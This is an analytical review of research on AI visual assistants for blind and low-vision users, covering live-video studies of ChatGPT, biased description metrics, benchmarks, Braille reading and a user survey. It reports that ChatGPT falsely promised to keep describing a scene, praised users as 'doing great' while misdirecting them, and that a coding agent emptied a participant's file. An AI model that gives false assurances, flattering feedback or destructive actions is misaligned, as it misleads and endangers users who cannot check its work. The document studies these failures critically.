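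People can suggest an answer without meaning to. Someone with an allergy who asks "There are no nuts in this, are there?" has told the model what they hope to hear. Similarly, the woman with the spray bottles had noticed that if she asked whether there were any signs, ChatGPT tended to assume that there were.

### A promise to keep watching

All eight participants tried to get ChatGPT to describe things continuously, and none succeeded. One man told ChatGPT that he would rotate a spice bottle and asked it to say when it could read the main label. It agreed, then stayed silent while he turned the bottle all the way round. He guessed that it could not read the label, but it may have been unable to speak without another question, so he could not tell from its silence whether the label was readable.

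OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the older voice mode as turn-based, meaning the model had to wait for the user to stop speaking before it responded. That fits the participants' experience, in which ChatGPT could answer a question but said nothing when a label came into view.

Most participants asked ChatGPT whether it could describe what it saw as they moved, and it falsely assured them that it could. One man told it he doubted it would describe anything new unless he asked a specific question. ChatGPT said it would, so he asked it to go ahead. It listed some wall panels, a screen and a table, then said nothing as he panned the camera around.

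Users compensated by repeating their questions. One woman asked "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times before ChatGPT located it. That was only tedious, but another woman asked ChatGPT to tell her when there were obstacles in her way. A user who relied on it for this could take its silence to mean that the path was clear.

### Wrong directions and an unheard warning

Every participant found ChatGPT's directions inaccurate or unclear. It told one woman there was a staircase behind her, although the camera was pointing forwards and the researchers' video showed no staircase there. It told another to turn around when she had already done so. These errors went beyond the problem with Be My AI's image-frame references, which were hard to use even when correct.

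The umbrella was on a table in front of the participants. ChatGPT told one of them that it was inside her bed, but the room had no bed. It gave another woman several places to look, including under the table and in a bag. She liked these suggestions, and Chang and colleagues also judge them more favorably, but they still look like the same kind of guess, based on where people tend to leave umbrellas. Such a list can help someone decide where to search next, but it doesn't replace finding the umbrella in the video.

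ChatGPT kept telling participants that they were doing great or were almost there, even when it had misled them. One woman worried that someone might hear this just as they were about to step off an edge.

OpenAI had warned against such uses. When video mode opened, the company displayed a message advising users not to rely on it for live navigation or for decisions that could affect their health or safety. But the message disappeared quickly, and screen readers could not read it. The app's designers, too, had assumed that users could see. This problem should be easy to fix, since a voice assistant could speak the warning before its first answer. The warning also applies to reading labels, because checking a snack for an allergen is a decision about health.

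Participants were cautious even without the warning. One man combined information from ChatGPT with what he could hear, and insisted that such tools would never replace ordinary mobility skills. In hallways, cane users asked about signs and lifts, and seldom about obstacles a cane would find. But participants had two researchers beside them who would step in if necessary, so the study can't show how careful people would be alone.

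### Is the training data to blame?

The woman with the spray bottles thought ChatGPT "was trained for sighted people but not blind people". Chang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the general answers. Earlier research found that blind people's questions tend to be more urgent and less subjective than those of sighted people. A model trained mostly on sighted people's questions might therefore be too likely to give general information about seasoning.

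This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it, and there are other possible causes. The ingredients were out of view, and a model that fails to detect this may answer from general knowledge, regardless of where its training data came from. Some of the requests to look may also come from a tendency to end responses with a question. ChatGPT asked one participant whether she collected souvenir cups and another whether she was in a studio. For most users, a question about what they can see is as harmless as these.

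Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer some indirect evidence in *Sighted by Default*. They built a live-video assistant for blind users called VIA-Agent, using a model from Doubao, a Chinese general-purpose assistant. They gave the model detailed instructions and worked examples rather than retraining it, limited the length of its replies, and told it to flag or withhold uncertain claims. Nine blind or low-vision people then used VIA-Agent, the ordinary Doubao app and Be My AI to find their way to places and pick out objects.

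Two annotators marked every response that contained visual language that didn't help with the task, such as "look at", "you can see" or a reference to colour alone. They found it in 89.8% of Doubao's responses, 81.8% of Be My AI's and 31.3% of VIA-Agent's. This language may come from the training data, but developers can apparently avoid much of it without changing that data. Be My AI's high rate suggests that designing a product for blind people isn't enough to prevent it.

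The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Even one such phrase counted against a response, so VIA-Agent's shorter replies had an advantage. The researchers were also testing their own system, and they do not mention hiding from the annotators which assistant produced each response. The percentages cannot be used as a ChatGPT error rate either, because they cover more than requests to look and come from tasks that did not involve reading ingredients.

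Other assistants also seem to fill gaps with general knowledge, as ChatGPT does. Zhao and colleagues report that Doubao often gave wrong directions because it relied on online information instead of what the camera showed. In their earlier interviews, one user complained that AI filled in what it could not see clearly, without telling her.

It is still unclear why VIA-Agent's instructions seem to have worked when ChatGPT's users got so little from mentioning their blindness. The instructions were far more detailed, but the models and tasks also differed. A direct test would give one model the same video and question three times, with no mention of blindness, a brief mention, and detailed instructions.

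### No retest, and soon no live video

No one appears to have published a retest of ChatGPT's live video with blind users. But the Michigan results may have stayed relevant for longer than their age suggests, because the default voice mode that OpenAI replaced in July 2026 was based on a model from the GPT-4o era (Willison, 2026).

Little time remains for a retest. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice*, video works only with the older voice option, Advanced, which the company will retire on 11 December 2026. Its replacement, Live, accepts images but not video. In July, OpenAI said it was working to add video soon. Once Advanced is gone, blind ChatGPT users will have to go back to sending photos until Live supports video, or switch to another product with a live camera, such as Gemini Live.

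If video returns, the new models may be better suited to it. They take in speech continuously while they talk, and can decide many times a second whether to speak. If they handled video the same way, a user might turn a bottle and hear when the ingredient list came into view. But a model that speaks at the right moment could still recite a typical recipe instead of reading the label, so a new study should include the seasoning bottles.

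## Image descriptions written and scored by sighted people

The woman with the spray bottles thought ChatGPT had been trained for sighted people. A model can reflect sighted people's judgement even if nobody stated that as a goal. Developers often get their examples of good image descriptions from people who can see the images. They then train models to write similar descriptions, and may compare models by how closely their output resembles the examples.

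### How the less useful description can score higher

A reference-based metric scores a description by comparing it with human-written references. It can miss a serious error, such as "pears" for "peaches", and it can penalise useful detail. *Creating a More Accessible Internet* (2022), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives the example of a soccer team photo that accompanies a story about the players' unusual hairstyles. Suppose the reference is "a soccer team playing on a field", and two models describe the photo.

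| Description | Words also in the reference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A soccer team standing on a field | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| A soccer team playing on a field, some with shaved heads and others with long braids | 7 of 16 | 44% |

The descriptions are scored with BLEU-1. When a description is at least as long as the reference, this is the share of its words that also appear in the reference. The first description scores almost twice as high as the second, although it gets the action wrong and leaves out the hair. The second contains the whole reference but scores lower because it adds nine words, which are the ones a reader of this story needs most.

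A formula that gave more weight to covering the whole reference could rank the second description higher. A better reference would also help, but someone describing the photo without seeing the story has no particular reason to mention hair.

### Closer to sighted ratings than to BLV ratings

In *Reference-Based Metrics Are Biased Against Blind and Low-Vision Users' Image Description Preferences*, Kapur and Kreiss (2024) tested whether reference-based metrics agree better with sighted people or with blind and low-vision (BLV) people. They used ratings from a 2022 study in which crowd workers described 18 images, each of which appeared in three Wikipedia articles. Sighted and BLV participants then rated the descriptions. According to Stanford HAI, the two groups' ratings were highly correlated, but BLV participants rated longer descriptions higher than sighted participants did.

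Kapur and Kreiss scored each description against the others written for the same image and article, which gave them 68 examples. They used four versions of BLEU, which match single words or sequences of up to four words. They also used METEOR, which counts synonyms as matches, and ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that two descriptions share in the same order. All six scores correlated more strongly with sighted people's ratings than with those of blind and low-vision (BLV) people, and more of the correlations with sighted ratings were statistically significant.

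The consistent direction across the six scores is suggestive, but the scores are closely related, so they are not independent confirmations. With 68 examples, a correlation must reach about 0.24 to be significant at the 5% level. Chance could easily produce the difference between a correlation of 0.25, which is significant, and one of 0.22, which is not. Kapur and Kreiss report no test of the difference between the groups. If each description had fewer BLV ratings than sighted ones, the BLV averages would be noisier, and that alone could lower the correlation.

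Length is their most convincing explanation. BLV participants clearly preferred longer descriptions, but none of the scores rose significantly with length. This preference probably doesn't extend to every situation. Someone reading an encyclopedia article has more time for a long description than someone holding a can of soup, and Be My AI users complained about long descriptions when they wanted one fact.

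Context also affected how closely the scores matched people's ratings. When Kapur and Kreiss pooled the references from all three articles, for a total of 250 examples, the correlations with BLV ratings mostly fell and those with sighted ratings rose. For the soccer photo, pooling would mean comparing a description of the players' hair with references written for an article on advertising. But the effect depended on the formula. METEOR and ROUGE-L agreed better with both groups when the articles were kept apart, while BLEU-1 and BLEU-2 agreed worse.

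Adding references improved agreement with both groups for METEOR, ROUGE-L and the BLEU versions that match longer sequences, but reduced it for BLEU-1 and BLEU-2. Few descriptions had as many as eight references, so the results for large numbers of references are uncertain. More references can reduce the effect of one writer's quirks, but not of a habit that all the writers share.

### Newer scores and the few blind people behind them

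The formulas in that study date from 2002 to 2005. Developers have since tried to base scores on what blind and low-vision people say they want, but it is hard to find enough of them to do the scoring.

Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, began by having blind and low-vision participants, six in the first round, rate descriptions of street scenes on, for example, how afraid the description made them and whether they could act on it. The participants preferred directions and distances in metres or steps to generic warnings such as "watch out for cars".

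The researchers considered it impractical to recruit enough blind and low-vision people for the large dataset, so they used 25 sighted annotators. Sighted people could not say how afraid a blind listener would feel, so the researchers replaced that question with checks for hazards and invented details. They replaced the question about acting on the description with checks of direction and distance. These checks are useful, but a description could pass all of them and still frighten or annoy a blind pedestrian.

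Sighted people's ratings are a risky substitute for blind people's. In *Generating Contextually-Relevant Navigation Instructions for Blind and Low Vision People* (2024), blind and low-vision (BLV) participants rated the instructions less useful than sighted participants did, and one BLV participant found some of them wordy or condescending. The BLV group was small, though.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) went further in *PAVE* by having models apply the criteria. They started with videos and questions from blind people, then set six criteria for good answers that closely match those of Kim and colleagues. One model scored the existing reference answers out of 100, and another rewrote those that scored below 85. Four reviewers checked the results against the videos. The preferences of a small number of BLV people became rules for the answers to 4,762 questions. If those rules leave out something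 that other blind people care about, training on more of these answers will not correct the omission.

Researchers can ask BLV people directly on a somewhat larger scale. In *VideoA11y* (2025), 40 BLV participants compared AI video descriptions that followed accessibility guidelines with descriptions by human novices, without knowing which was which. They rated the AI descriptions higher on all four measures, including clarity and accuracy. A description written by a person is therefore not automatically a good standard. Thirty-four participants were legally blind and six were completely blind, so the result is weaker evidence about people with no sight.

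*Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (Venugopalan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer scores against BLV ratings. Teams of one blind and one sighted professional produced the reference narrations for YouTube videos. Seven BLV participants each rated AI narrations of four videos, and a model scored the same narrations both against the professional version and against the video itself.

| What the model scored | Correlation with BLV ratings, using the reference | Correlation with BLV ratings, using the video |
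|---|---|---|
| Descriptiveness | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Clarity | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy | −0.26 | 0.24 |

With only 28 ratings, neither accuracy figure can be distinguished from zero. But the improvement in descriptiveness fits the researchers' explanation that a five-minute video can be described well in many ways, so scoring against one description penalises correct details that its writers left out. Having a blind co-author does not solve that problem.

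Like the trust ratings in the VisionPal study, the accuracy ratings do not reflect errors that the listeners had no way to notice. Blind people are the right judges of whether a description is useful, but establishing whether it is true requires someone who can see the image or some other independent check.

### Short hair and other clues to identity

Descriptions of people also depend on what sighted describers choose to infer. In *It's Complicated* (Bennett, Gleason and colleagues, 2021), 25 screen-reader users discussed how descriptions should treat race, gender and disability. All were people of colour, non-binary or transgender, and some were more than one of these.

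Participants wanted the description to use the photographed person's own words when the describer knows that person. If the describer can't ask, 24 of the 25 preferred concrete details such as skin tone to labels for race or gender. A description can mention a white cane, for example, without guessing at a diagnosis. Two participants objected that this wording could withhold information. They argued that if a sighted describer has made an assumption about someone's identity, blind people should hear it too.

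Automated guesses about a person's age and gender can be unreliable. One participant, who is neither a man nor a woman, took several photos of themselves with Seeing AI, which guessed both at the time. The app sometimes described a 35-year-old woman and sometimes a 50-year-old man.

Participants disagreed about whether AI should describe these traits. Six wanted companies to release such features and improve them over time, nine wanted safeguards first, and ten doubted that AI was suitable. The researchers recruited through activist groups, so these views may not be typical. The interviews also predate today's multimodal models.

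Be My AI, a newer app, still made the same kind of guess. One user told Adnin and Das (2024) that it assumed a child with short hair was a boy. A sighted person might guess the same but could look at the picture again, while a blind listener who hears "a boy" does not learn that the guess is based on a haircut. "A child with short hair" would be safer and more informative. Such wording might also let an app answer some of the appearance questions that GPT-4o refused in the VisionPal diaries.

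### Courage and pity

In the same interviews, participants reported stereotypes about blindness. Adnin and Das spoke to 19 blind people who used chatbots or Be My AI, according to a conference summary from AFB (2024). Two asked ChatGPT for a story about a blind person travelling to a new country, and the stories called the traveller "courageous" and "resilient". One of the two said this was not a major problem but noted that not all blind people are courageous. Another participant asked for a story about a disabled person going on an adventure, but in the story a family went on the adventure and the disabled person stayed at home.

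Three participants asked ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot for information related to blindness and received an apology for their blindness. One said she didn't need that from an AI and wanted to move on. Some participants explained to the chatbot why the reaction was inappropriate, hoping the company would use their chats to improve it.

An answer that begins with pity can still be usable, unlike one that tells a blind person to read a label, but it takes longer to hear and may discourage people from mentioning their blindness when doing so would help. One participant suspected that most of the training data about disabled people came from non-disabled writers. That would explain both the praise and the pity, but the interviews could not test it. The interviews also involved older models, including ChatGPT 3.5, so they cannot show how often current ones respond this way. *Interface Support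 for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that image generators still often produce stereotypes of disabled people.

### Software instructions that need a mouse

"Click the blue button in the corner" is of little use to a screen reader user, because it omits the button's name and is written for someone using a mouse. In *From Struggle to Success*, Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) watched 12 blind people try unfamiliar tasks in Word or Excel. The participants' usual tools, mostly chatbots or web searches, often gave them visual instructions and rarely gave keyboard shortcuts unless they asked. Only two participants mentioned their screen reader or requested non-visual instructions. One participant said he had to adapt the instructions he found to the way he works.

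The participants also tried AskEase, an assistant that the researchers built with GPT-5. The researchers told the model to give keyboard commands, use the names of buttons and menus that a screen reader speaks, and keep its steps short. AskEase also receives a screenshot and a record of what the user has pressed and heard. In one example, a user wants page numbers on the left, but the screen reader calls the options only "page number 1" and "page number 2". Sighted users can see where each option puts the number, so AskEase tells the blind user which one puts it on the left.

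Participants completed an average of 1.5 of two tasks within 20 minutes using AskEase, compared with 0.5 using their usual tools. The difference can't be attributed to the wording alone, because AskEase also had access to the screen and software manuals. A fairer test of the wording would give an ordinary chatbot the same screenshot and manuals.

One participant did better with his usual tool, a coding agent that finished both Excel tasks in under eight minutes. He did not have to open Excel, so he needed no directions to its buttons. But the agent emptied his file at one point, and he had to recover by making a copy.

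In a separate test, two researchers turned off their displays and followed AskEase's instructions for 45 tasks in 12 programs. They completed 18 after one request and another 25 after asking for further help, or 95.6%. One task they failed was to draw a red circle in Paint, for which AskEase told them to drag the mouse. It also invented menu items and shortcuts in Chrome. Instructions that suit a screen reader can still be wrong, and a blind user may spend a long time searching for a menu item that does not exist.

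### Say the measure, track and time

On 3 December, Georgia Tech (2026) announced research on what blind students want from an AI assistant. For the study, reported in *Human–AI Interaction for Accessible CS Learning*, Ding, Smith and colleagues (2026) worked with five high school students, two blind and three with low vision, and two of their teachers. The students and teachers discussed and acted out how an assistant might work in EarSketch, a website that teaches programming through music.

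In the EarSketch study, one student with low vision explained that "non-visual students don't use cursors" and asked for the measure, track and time instead of visual directions. Others wanted the assistant to name the line of code that contained a mistake, explain the problem and then offer a correction. EarSketch has no generative AI, so the study did not measure how often an assistant omits information or presumes sight.

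A line number, like "the second shelf from the top" for the Be My AI user looking for food, lets the user find the place without knowing what the screen or photo looks like. It works equally well for sighted programmers, so an assistant could use it by default without asking whether the user can see.

The researchers propose that assistants respond to what the student is doing and guide them step by step. These ideas are sensible but come from one small group, most of whom had some sight. According to Georgia Tech, the team plans to build an assistant and evaluate it in classrooms.

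### Visual details that blind people want

Removing every visual word from descriptions would be a mistake. Bennett and colleagues found that participants wanted to know more about people's appearance than descriptions usually included. Seventeen of the 25 had visual memories of people's features. One participant described her own photos as vividly as she could, including her jewellery and the colours of her clothes. In the YouTube study, several blind and low-vision participants preferred the AI's denser visual detail for travel and action videos, but favoured the professionals' more concise narration for videos with a lot of talking.

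Some blind people also want descriptions to convey an impression. Elisa Kreiss, who led the 2022 Wikipedia study, told Stanford HAI that a description may need to say that a dog is cute, depending on the context. Yet one VisionPal user found it manipulative when the app called a scene warm. A setting that lets each user choose would serve them better than a general rule.

Even a detail that people want can be hard to use. One of Bennett and colleagues' participants considered skin tone useful information but asked what "medium skin tone" means to someone who cannot perceive colour. The description could add a comparison or explain why the detail matters in the photo. A different problem arises when a description identifies an object only by colour. A blind shopper told to "take the blue bottle" can't tell which one it is, but "take the blue bottle, second from the left" gives its position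 as well as its colour.

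## Benchmarks built from blind users' tasks

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with sighted people's descriptions by testing models on tasks blind people need help with. In 2025, Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues surveyed users and then tested twelve models on five tasks (*Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*). Two benchmarks from 2026 are *VIABLE*, which tests whether a model can find the faults in an assistant's answer, and *VIABench*, which tests how well models help people in first-person videos. *VIABLE* has a category for omitted information, but neither benchmark has one for answers that presume sight.

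### A survey and five tasks

The survey found that many visually impaired people already used multimodal models. Their concerns included complex scenes, context and cultural sensitivity, which matter most to people who cannot check what a picture shows any other way.

Karamolegkou and colleagues based their five tasks on these answers. The tasks included answering questions in several languages and about videos, and reading Braille from images. The researchers concluded that the twelve models still hallucinated and needed to improve at Braille, languages other than English, and recognising assistive objects.

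Assistive objects, such as white canes, are easy to overlook in a general test. A model that doesn't recognise a cane might mistake it for a pole and warn the user about an obstacle. *VIABench* addresses this in its instructions for obstacle warnings, which tell models to ignore canes and guide dogs.

Language matters for labels because people buy imported food. *VisAssist* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on videos recorded by visually impaired people and found that the models read text poorly in bad conditions, especially text in non-Latin scripts, which an English-only benchmark would not test.

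These are mostly tests of what a model can read or recognise, not of what it includes in a description.

Karamolegkou and colleagues also trained a model to read Braille, using computer-generated pictures. In *Learning to Read Braille* (Jangra, Gawane and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on the same pictures perfectly transcribed 55% of unseen generated examples, but only one of 215 real photos of letter-by-letter Braille. When the researchers trained the same model on pictures with more realistic paper, lighting and camera angles, it got 72% to 76% of a slightly larger set of real photos right, so the original training pictures were a large part of the problem.

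A quarter of the new training texts had scrambled letters, so the model had to read the dots instead of guessing likely words. Similar training might help models read the doses on medicine labels.

### Twelve kinds of fault

Having people rate thousands of answers is slow and expensive, so developers often use a model to rate them instead. They may also train assistants on the model's ratings, in which case a fault the model misses may never be corrected.

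*VIABLE*, a benchmark from May 2026, tests such judges using good answers to questions about videos. Claude Sonnet 4.6 inserted one or two faults into each answer, drawn from twelve types. Seven models, including Claude itself, then had to name the faults.

| Type | What counts |
|---|---|
| Entity or attribute error | Names something that isn't there, or gets its number or state wrong |
| Spatial mapping error | Gives a wrong position or direction |
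| Text or detail miss | Misreads text or overlooks a small but critical detail |
| Evidence omission | Leaves out critical visible information or doesn't mention uncertainty |
| Temporal or step error | Skips a step or puts steps in the wrong order |
| Unjustified inference | States a guess as fact |
| Internal contradiction | Makes two claims that conflict |
| Safety violation | Gives risky advice or omits a necessary warning |
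| Non-actionable guidance | Gives the user nothing concrete to do |
| Failure to ask for clarification | Doesn't question an unclear scene or suggest another picture |
| Redundant output | Makes the user listen to irrelevant content |
| Truncated output | Stops before giving the essential information |

The closest type to a sighted assumption is non-actionable guidance. But "check the label" is a concrete action, even though a blind person can't take it without help. The judge's instructions mention that the user is blind, so a good judge might still flag it. "Top left of the image" is even harder to classify, because the position may be correct. The researchers could add a thirteenth type fairly easily by inserting phrases like these into good answers.

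Only about half of the benchmark's 10,595 source questions, the 5,376 from *VisAssist*, are about videos that visually impaired people recorded. Another 2,014 are about short walking clips, which the *VIABench* paper traces to YouTube travel videos made for sighted viewers. A model wrote the other 3,205 questions, which are about videos of hands handling objects.

Gao and colleagues also found that models could not distinguish missing information from a poor recording, and invented answers as a result. The man with the soup can would have to turn it if the information was missing, or hold it still if the recording was poor. *VIABLE* classifies both cases as failure to ask for clarification.

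### Scoring an answer about cereal

Suppose a woman photographs a box of honey oat cereal with "Contains almonds" printed legibly on the front. She asks what it is, and the assistant correctly identifies the brand and type of cereal but does not mention the almonds.

The answer is correct by the standard that Garg and colleagues used for product photos, because it gives the right type, brand and variety. But it leaves out a visible and critical warning, which *VIABLE* classes as an evidence omission. Other versions of the exchange would also identify the product correctly but have different faults.

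| Situation | Product accuracy | Likely fault type |
|---|---|---|
| She asks what it is, and the answer leaves out the visible warning | Correct | Evidence omission |
| She asks if it is safe with a nut allergy, and the answer names the cereal and says yes | Correct | Safety violation and evidence omission |
| She asks the same question, but the warning is on another side and the answer doesn't suggest turning the box | Correct | Failure to ask for clarification |
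| The answer names the cereal and tells her to read the visible warning herself | Correct | Evidence omission, perhaps with non-actionable guidance |

The types overlap. The missing almond warning fits the definitions of evidence omission, missed detail and safety violation, but a judge can name at most two faults. If the researchers had labelled it an evidence omission and the judge chose the other two types, the judge would be marked wrong even though it had detected the missing warning. Some of the judges' low scores may therefore come from disagreements over how to label a fault.

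The types also don't reflect how serious an omission is. One of the benchmark's examples omits a seating area, which counts the same as omitting the almonds would. Judges must list the worst fault first, but the order does not affect their score.

In *PAVE*, Li and colleagues score correctness first and then rate quality separately from 0 to 5, so the cereal answer could be correct and still lose points for being insufficient. Training three older open models with this scheme made them slightly more accurate (by 0.8% to 4.3%) and shortened their answers by up to half. This suggests that developers can ask for sufficient answers without getting long ones, although the study does not report how many allergen warnings the shorter answers kept.

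### Judges that miss omissions

GPT-5.4, the best judge, named the inserted fault only 52.6% of the time, even with two guesses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 45.9%, and the five open models scored between 14.9% and 24.6%. Picking two of the twelve fault types at random would be right 16.7% of the time, so the weakest judge did no better than chance. When an answer contained two faults, GPT-5.4 found both in 20.6% of cases.

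In a check of 200 altered answers, the researchers found the intended fault in 94.8% and an unintended one in 6.8%. A perfect judge would therefore probably have scored slightly below 100%, but these imperfections are much too small to explain the results.

Omissions, contradictions and failures to ask for clarification were the three error types that were hardest for both GPT-5.4 and Claude to catch. A judge can check the video for an invented object, but to catch an omission it has to work out what the answer should have included. Automatic scores from such a judge will probably make assistants' answers look more complete than they are.

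The judges had other biases too. When comparing its own answer with the reference answer, GPT-5.4 chose its own 94.2% of the time, whichever came first. Its answers may sometimes have been better, so this may not all be bias. A fairer test would also have a different model judge the same pairs.

Some of the models used as judges chose padded answers more often than not. MiniCPM-V 4.5 chose the padded version of an answer in 80.3% of comparisons, while GPT-5.4 did so in only 2.9%. But GPT-5.4 was inconsistent, giving the same diagnosis three times in a row for only 65.9% of answers.

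Giving the judges tools and having them check one group of faults at a time raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on single faults by about two to six percentage points. The tools find objects, estimate distances and track movement, but none is a dedicated text reader, so they would probably help more in catching a description that omits a chair than one that omits a nut warning. They also increased the time per answer from about 13.5 seconds to between 64 and 124, which is acceptable for a benchmark but too slow for someone waiting for help reading a cereal box.

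Two blind or low-vision people then compared pairs of answers, one that a model had revised using the ordinary judge's feedback and one revised using the improved judge's. They preferred the answer revised with the improved judge's feedback in 27 of 40 comparisons and the other answer in seven. The researchers asked them about clarity, usefulness and safety, but not whether the answers matched the videos.

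### What a score of 28.8 means

The *VIABench* dataset, by researchers at Nanjing University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, contains 761 first-person videos totaling almost 47 hours. Visually impaired people posted 530 of the videos online. Sighted annotators acted out the other 231, because real recordings of people following step-by-step guidance were scarce. Real questions were also scarce, so annotators made up some of the questions.

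In the reminder task, a model has to alert the user without being asked, for example when an obstacle is near. In the second task, it answers a question, and in the third, it guides the user through several steps, such as finding the button for the fifth floor in a lift. One reference answer tells the user that they are touching the door-close button and should move their hand down three slots. One Be My AI user had asked for directions like this, given relative to her hand.

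GPT-5 rates each response from 0 to 1 on how closely it matches the reference, and the score is the average rating multiplied by 100. A score of 62.9 therefore means an average rating of 0.629, not that 62.9% of the answers were right.

| Model | Reminders | Questions | Guided interaction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.9 | 62.9 | 51.7 | 28.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.3 | 58.8 | 43.5 | 27.1 |
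| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 56.6 | 43.5 | 25.2 |

GPT-5's overall score of 28.8 is below the plain average of its three task scores, 45.5, so the overall score must give more weight to reminders. The paper does not state the weights, but if the overall score is a weighted average, reminders carry between 77% and 83% of the weight. They cover 21 situations, nearly all to do with getting around, such as stairs, crossings and escalators. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to how well GPT-5 reads food or medicine labels. The score for questions is more relevant, though many of the questions also concern navigation.

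GPT-5 was both the judge and the top scorer, which is a concern because GPT-5.4 strongly preferred its own answers. Comparing each response with a reference may limit this bias, but GPT-5 leads Gemini by only 1.7 points overall. Scoring the responses with a second judge would show whether the lead is real.

One strength of the reminder task is that it penalizes missed warnings. If a pedestrian is approaching on the left and the model doesn't warn the user in time, it scores zero for that event. However, the scoring formulas don't deduct points for needless warnings.

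In the two situations relevant to photographing labels, GPT-5 scored 25.7 for telling users that something was covering part of the lens and 42.9 for telling them about problems such as overexposure or a camera pointing at the sky. It received only one frame at a time, so it might do better with continuous video.

### A washing machine display

The *VIABench* paper also gives an example of presuming sight. A blind user asks for the time remaining on a washing machine, but the display is too far away to read. The reference answer asks the user to move the camera closer.

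Two open models responded as if the user could see. Qwen2.5-VL 7B directed the user to notice the control panel, "which shows the remaining time". InternVL3.5 8B located the machine by its position in the image, on the right side of the frame, and described its display as visible on top without giving the time.

GPT-5 said the display wasn't readable and asked the user to move closer. But it also told the user to centre the black control panel, which is hard to do without seeing the screen. Gemini 2.5 Pro incorrectly gave a time of 25 minutes. The researchers list Gemini among the models that understood the user's needs, because it tried to read the display aloud.

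The researchers report that open models often made this kind of mistake, but they did not count the cases. Readers can't work out the frequency from the benchmark's scores, because an answer gets a low rating for not matching the reference, whether it presumes sight or gives a wrong number.

### Which failures newer models have faced

The published results for *VIABLE* and *VIABench* include no models from the second half of 2026. Braille is an exception among the abilities that Karamolegkou and colleagues tested, because Jangra and colleagues published results in October for several newer models on 259 real photos of Braille.

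GPT-5.6 Sol perfectly transcribed 11.2% of the photos of letter-by-letter Braille, and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol transcribed 54.0%. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 88.4% using tools to enlarge and filter the images, but took about three minutes per photo. The other 44 photos showed contracted Braille, in which one cell can stand for a whole word. GPT-6.1 Sol got 11.4% of these right, and Claude got 40.9%.

Blind people who know Braille can read it by touch, so the ability to read Braille from photos is probably more useful to people who don't, such as sighted relatives and teachers. GPT-6.1 Sol made different mistakes from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which repeated the same few wrong guesses 44 times, including "hello world" for eight unrelated photos. GPT-6.1 Sol did this only 11 times, but returned nothing for 30 of the 215 letter-by-letter photos. A blank is frustrating, but at least the user notices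 it. When GPT-6.1 Sol did return text for these photos, it was exactly right 63% of the time (116 of 185), so a user still couldn't rely on it.

The evidence on other failures varies in age.

| Failure | Retested on late-2026 models? | Models in the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading Braille | Yes | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Misreading small print on objects | Yes, by Tang and Shin | GPT-6 Astra and others |
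| Not noticing that part of an object is missing | Tested in October 2026 by Luo and colleagues, but not on labels | Nine models |
| Misnaming products in poor photos | Not in the main study | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| False answers about doses and other label text | Not in the main study | GPT-4o |
| Leaving a visible warning out of a description | Not in the main studies | GPT-4o and other older models |
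| Telling a blind user to look | Not in the main studies | ChatGPT's older live video, GPT-5 |

Accuracy on letter-by-letter Braille rose almost fivefold between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, so the older figures for labels may well be out of date. But a model that reads better may still fail to mention an ingredient such as almonds unless asked, or may still tell a blind person to look at the box.

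A retest should also check whether the model is using the photo. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of general visual reasoning, GPT-6 Astra passed 53.6% of the 522 tasks with the images and 6.6% without them. Even without an image, it stated that a seated musician could not touch the conductor because the conductor was too far away. Researchers could ask newer models the label questions from the VisionPal diaries with and without the photos.

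## The errors users report and how they check answers

In 2025, the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) asked users about AI errors they had noticed themselves, rather than those researchers find in benchmarks. About a fifth of the blind and low-vision people who used AI descriptions said that a mistake had hurt them or made their life harder.

### Harm in the AFB survey

Between 1 July and 15 October 2025, 1,735 American adults who used AI at least occasionally completed the survey, including 1,070 with disabilities. Silverman, Whistler and colleagues (2026) reported the main results in March in *The AI Quagmire*, and Hanuschock and Silverman (2026) analysed the answers about visual descriptions in August in *Innovation for Access*.

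Of the 368 blind and low-vision participants, 290 (79%) used AI to describe images or read text aloud. Of these users, 93% used it to read text and 76% used it for details of objects, such as what is in a can. About half used it at least once a day.

Sixty-one of the 290 BLV users (21%) said the AI had made a mistake that hurt them, compared with 29 of the 332 sighted users (9%). The March report counts 91 BLV or sighted disabled users who described such harm, while the August report counts 75. The August analysis left out people who turned out not to use visual descriptions, which may explain the difference.

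In both of the cases the two reports describe, the user turned to a person. One participant asked the AI for the directions for a tube of skin medicine, and it said to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The participant recognised the mistake and decided to stop using AI for such tasks and to confirm with a human. Another participant used AI to read and complete tax forms that did not work with a screen reader. The AI's information would have caused serious filing mistakes if the participant had not checked it with a person. Neither report covers how often users encountered errors or what they usually did about them.

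### What the 21% can and cannot show

The question was whether a harmful mistake had ever happened, so the 21% does not measure how often descriptions cause harm. If only one description in 1,550 caused harm, someone who got one description a day would still have a 21% chance of at least one harmful mistake in a year, and someone who got one a week would have a 3% chance.

Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that BLV users suffer more harm than sighted users because they can't check the image and because some rely on AI for medical or financial information. Both explanations are plausible, but more frequent use could also account for much of the gap, since only 9% of sighted users used descriptions daily.

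The survey misses harm from errors that nobody noticed. It also left out anyone who had given up AI, perhaps after a bad mistake. On the other hand, "made their life harder" could include errors that wasted only a few minutes. About 72% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, so the results may not apply to blind people in general.

Disabled users rated descriptions as more accurate than nondisabled users did, but rated automatic captions as less accurate. Silverman and colleagues infer that disabled people are better at detecting errors in captions than in descriptions. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because only 54 of the 527 disabled caption users in the August analysis were deaf or hard of hearing, and most of the others could presumably compare the captions with the speech.

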